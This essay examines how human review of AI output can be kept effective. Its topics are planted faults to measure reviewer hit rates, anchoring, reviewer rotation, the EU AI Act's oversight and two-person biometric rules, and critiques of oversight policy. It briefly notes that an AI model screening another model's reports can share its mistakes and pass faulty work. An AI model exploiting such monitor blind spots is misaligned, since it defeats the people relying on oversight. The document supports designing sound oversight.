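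A report or a legal argument has no such test. Relins and Birks note that an AI-written analysis can mislead by leaving out or overemphasising evidence, even if every statement in it is true. Reviewers might reasonably disagree about whether such an analysis is faulty, which makes it hard to train a risk score or measure how many faults the score misses. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers open-ended diagnosis separately from tasks such as reading scans. It finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy.

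The program in MASAI judged images of patients, not another AI system's work. A model that sorts another model's reports may share its mistakes and so rate faulty reports as low-risk. Automated tests could give coding teams something closer to a biopsy result for confirming whether those ratings were right, although tests often pass code that maintainers would reject.

### Keeping reviewers alert

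Airport X-ray machines can insert the image of a weapon into the picture of a passenger's bag, then show the screener whether she spotted it. The same method could keep reviewers of AI output alert and measure how many faults they catch. Suppose a reviewer reads 400 outputs a day, of which only 4 contain real faults, and her employer adds 16 with known faults. She has 4% more to read, but nearly 5% of what she sees is now faulty instead of 1%, which should make her less likely to miss faults because they are rare. After 20 working days she will have seen 320 planted faults, enough to estimate her hit rate on them to within about four or five percentage points.

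Planted targets helped in Becker and colleagues' experiments only when they closely resembled the real ones, so the employer should model the planted faults on real faults that reviewers have recently missed. It also has to keep track of the planted faults, so that any the reviewer misses can be removed before the work is used.

Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer prevents anchoring, but the screening trials don't show how much this helps in practice. MASAI had no group that saw the AI's marks from the start. In ScreenTrustCAD, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes, radiologists read the scans without seeing any AI results. Scans with a high AI score then went to a meeting for a joint decision, even if the radiologists had cleared them. This let the AI flag scans without influencing the first reading.

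It isn't clear that hiding everything is best. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies in which AI support increased detection by only 4% to 5%, compared with 29% in MASAI. One of the two studies used such a meeting. They suggest that radiologists in MASAI may have benefited from having the AI's information while they read. But the studies used different programs and procedures, so the comparison is weak. A compromise is to show reviewers how likely a fault is, but to hide the system's suggested location and answer until they have recorded their own.

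The evidence for rotating reviewers is mostly indirect. If people tire, sharing the work should help. On the fatigue curve Turan assumed, one reviewer with a capacity of 50 would catch 76% of the dangerous actions if she did 100 reviews, while two people who did 50 each would catch them all. Like a break, rotation would help less if reviewers have learned not to expect faults. It can also slow work that needs context, because a programmer who takes over halfway through an agent's task must first find out what it has done.

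### What European law requires

According to the European Commission's published text, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of a high-risk system to be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which it is used. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. The article does not require a person to approve every output, so a company could require approval for a few actions and monitor and inspect the rest, if that suits the risk.

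The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to match faces in a crowd against a list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. If each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 4% will get past both. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, 12% will. Working separately stops the second person from copying the first, but both still see the system's suggested match, which may lead them to the same mistake.

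The second check would also cause delay and stop some correct matches. If each person wrongly rejected 5% of correct matches, independently of the other, almost 10% would fail. The law exempts police, migration, border control and asylum authorities where the two-person requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. So the rule may not apply in some of the cases where a mistaken match could do most harm, such as an arrest.

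The EU has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones, and to August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The general start date had been August 2, 2026.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that human oversight rules can legitimise systems that governments should not use. People often cannot do the checking the rules require, but the promise of it makes a flawed system seem acceptable. When the system fails, the blame may fall on the front-line worker who was supposed to catch the mistake instead of the agency that chose the system. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to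 provide evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it.

Human oversight can supplement a sound system rather than replace it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after a high-risk system has met the Act's other requirements. Specialists in AI governance told IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, that human oversight is not meant to be a catch-all. A person with the power to refuse can still prevent harm in a case the system's designers did not foresee.

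This answers only part of the criticism, because Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many faults the overseers catch. An organisation could write good instructions, train its staff and still have reviewers who approve almost everything. Planted faults would provide some of the evidence Green asks for, and MASAI shows it is possible to test a whole arrangement of people and AI before adopting it widely.

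Relins and Birks make a more basic objection about general-purpose AI such as chatbots. With a narrow tool, such as one that estimates the risk of reoffending, the reviewer can contribute knowledge of the case that the tool lacks. A general-purpose model instead produces the analysis she would have written herself. To find an error in it, she must already know the right analysis or work it out. She can't really check the model's output without doing that work, but if she does it, the model has saved her little. Relins and Birks therefore call it "incoherent" to promise both the full productivity gain and meaningful human judgement.

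The argument is strongest for summaries. Suppose an analyst needs 80 minutes to read a case file and 40 to write a summary. If a model writes the summary, she must still read the file to check whether the summary left out anything important. Even if comparing the summary with the file takes no extra time, she saves only 40 of the 120 minutes. A police force that expected to save nearly all of that time could do so only by skipping the check.

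But a third is still a real saving, and some work is much easier to check than to produce. An analyst who asks a model to search thousands of messages for a threat can quickly check any message it finds, although she can't be sure the model found every threat. How much review conflicts with automation therefore depends on which errors matter. Checking a sample also gives up less of the saving than checking everything. If analysts wrote their own summaries of a few hundred randomly chosen files, the force could estimate how often the model left out something important. But this audit wouldn't protect people affected by mistakes in the other files.

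Relins and Birks want police forces to stop using general-purpose AI in their operations until researchers have developed ways to evaluate it for specific police tasks and shown how it behaves in them. They warn that a force that comes to depend on such a system will find it hard to give up. A limited trial could produce some of that evidence without committing the whole force, as MASAI did for breast screening. But the force would first have to agree on what counts as a serious error in a summary, and have people read enough of the original files to find such errors.
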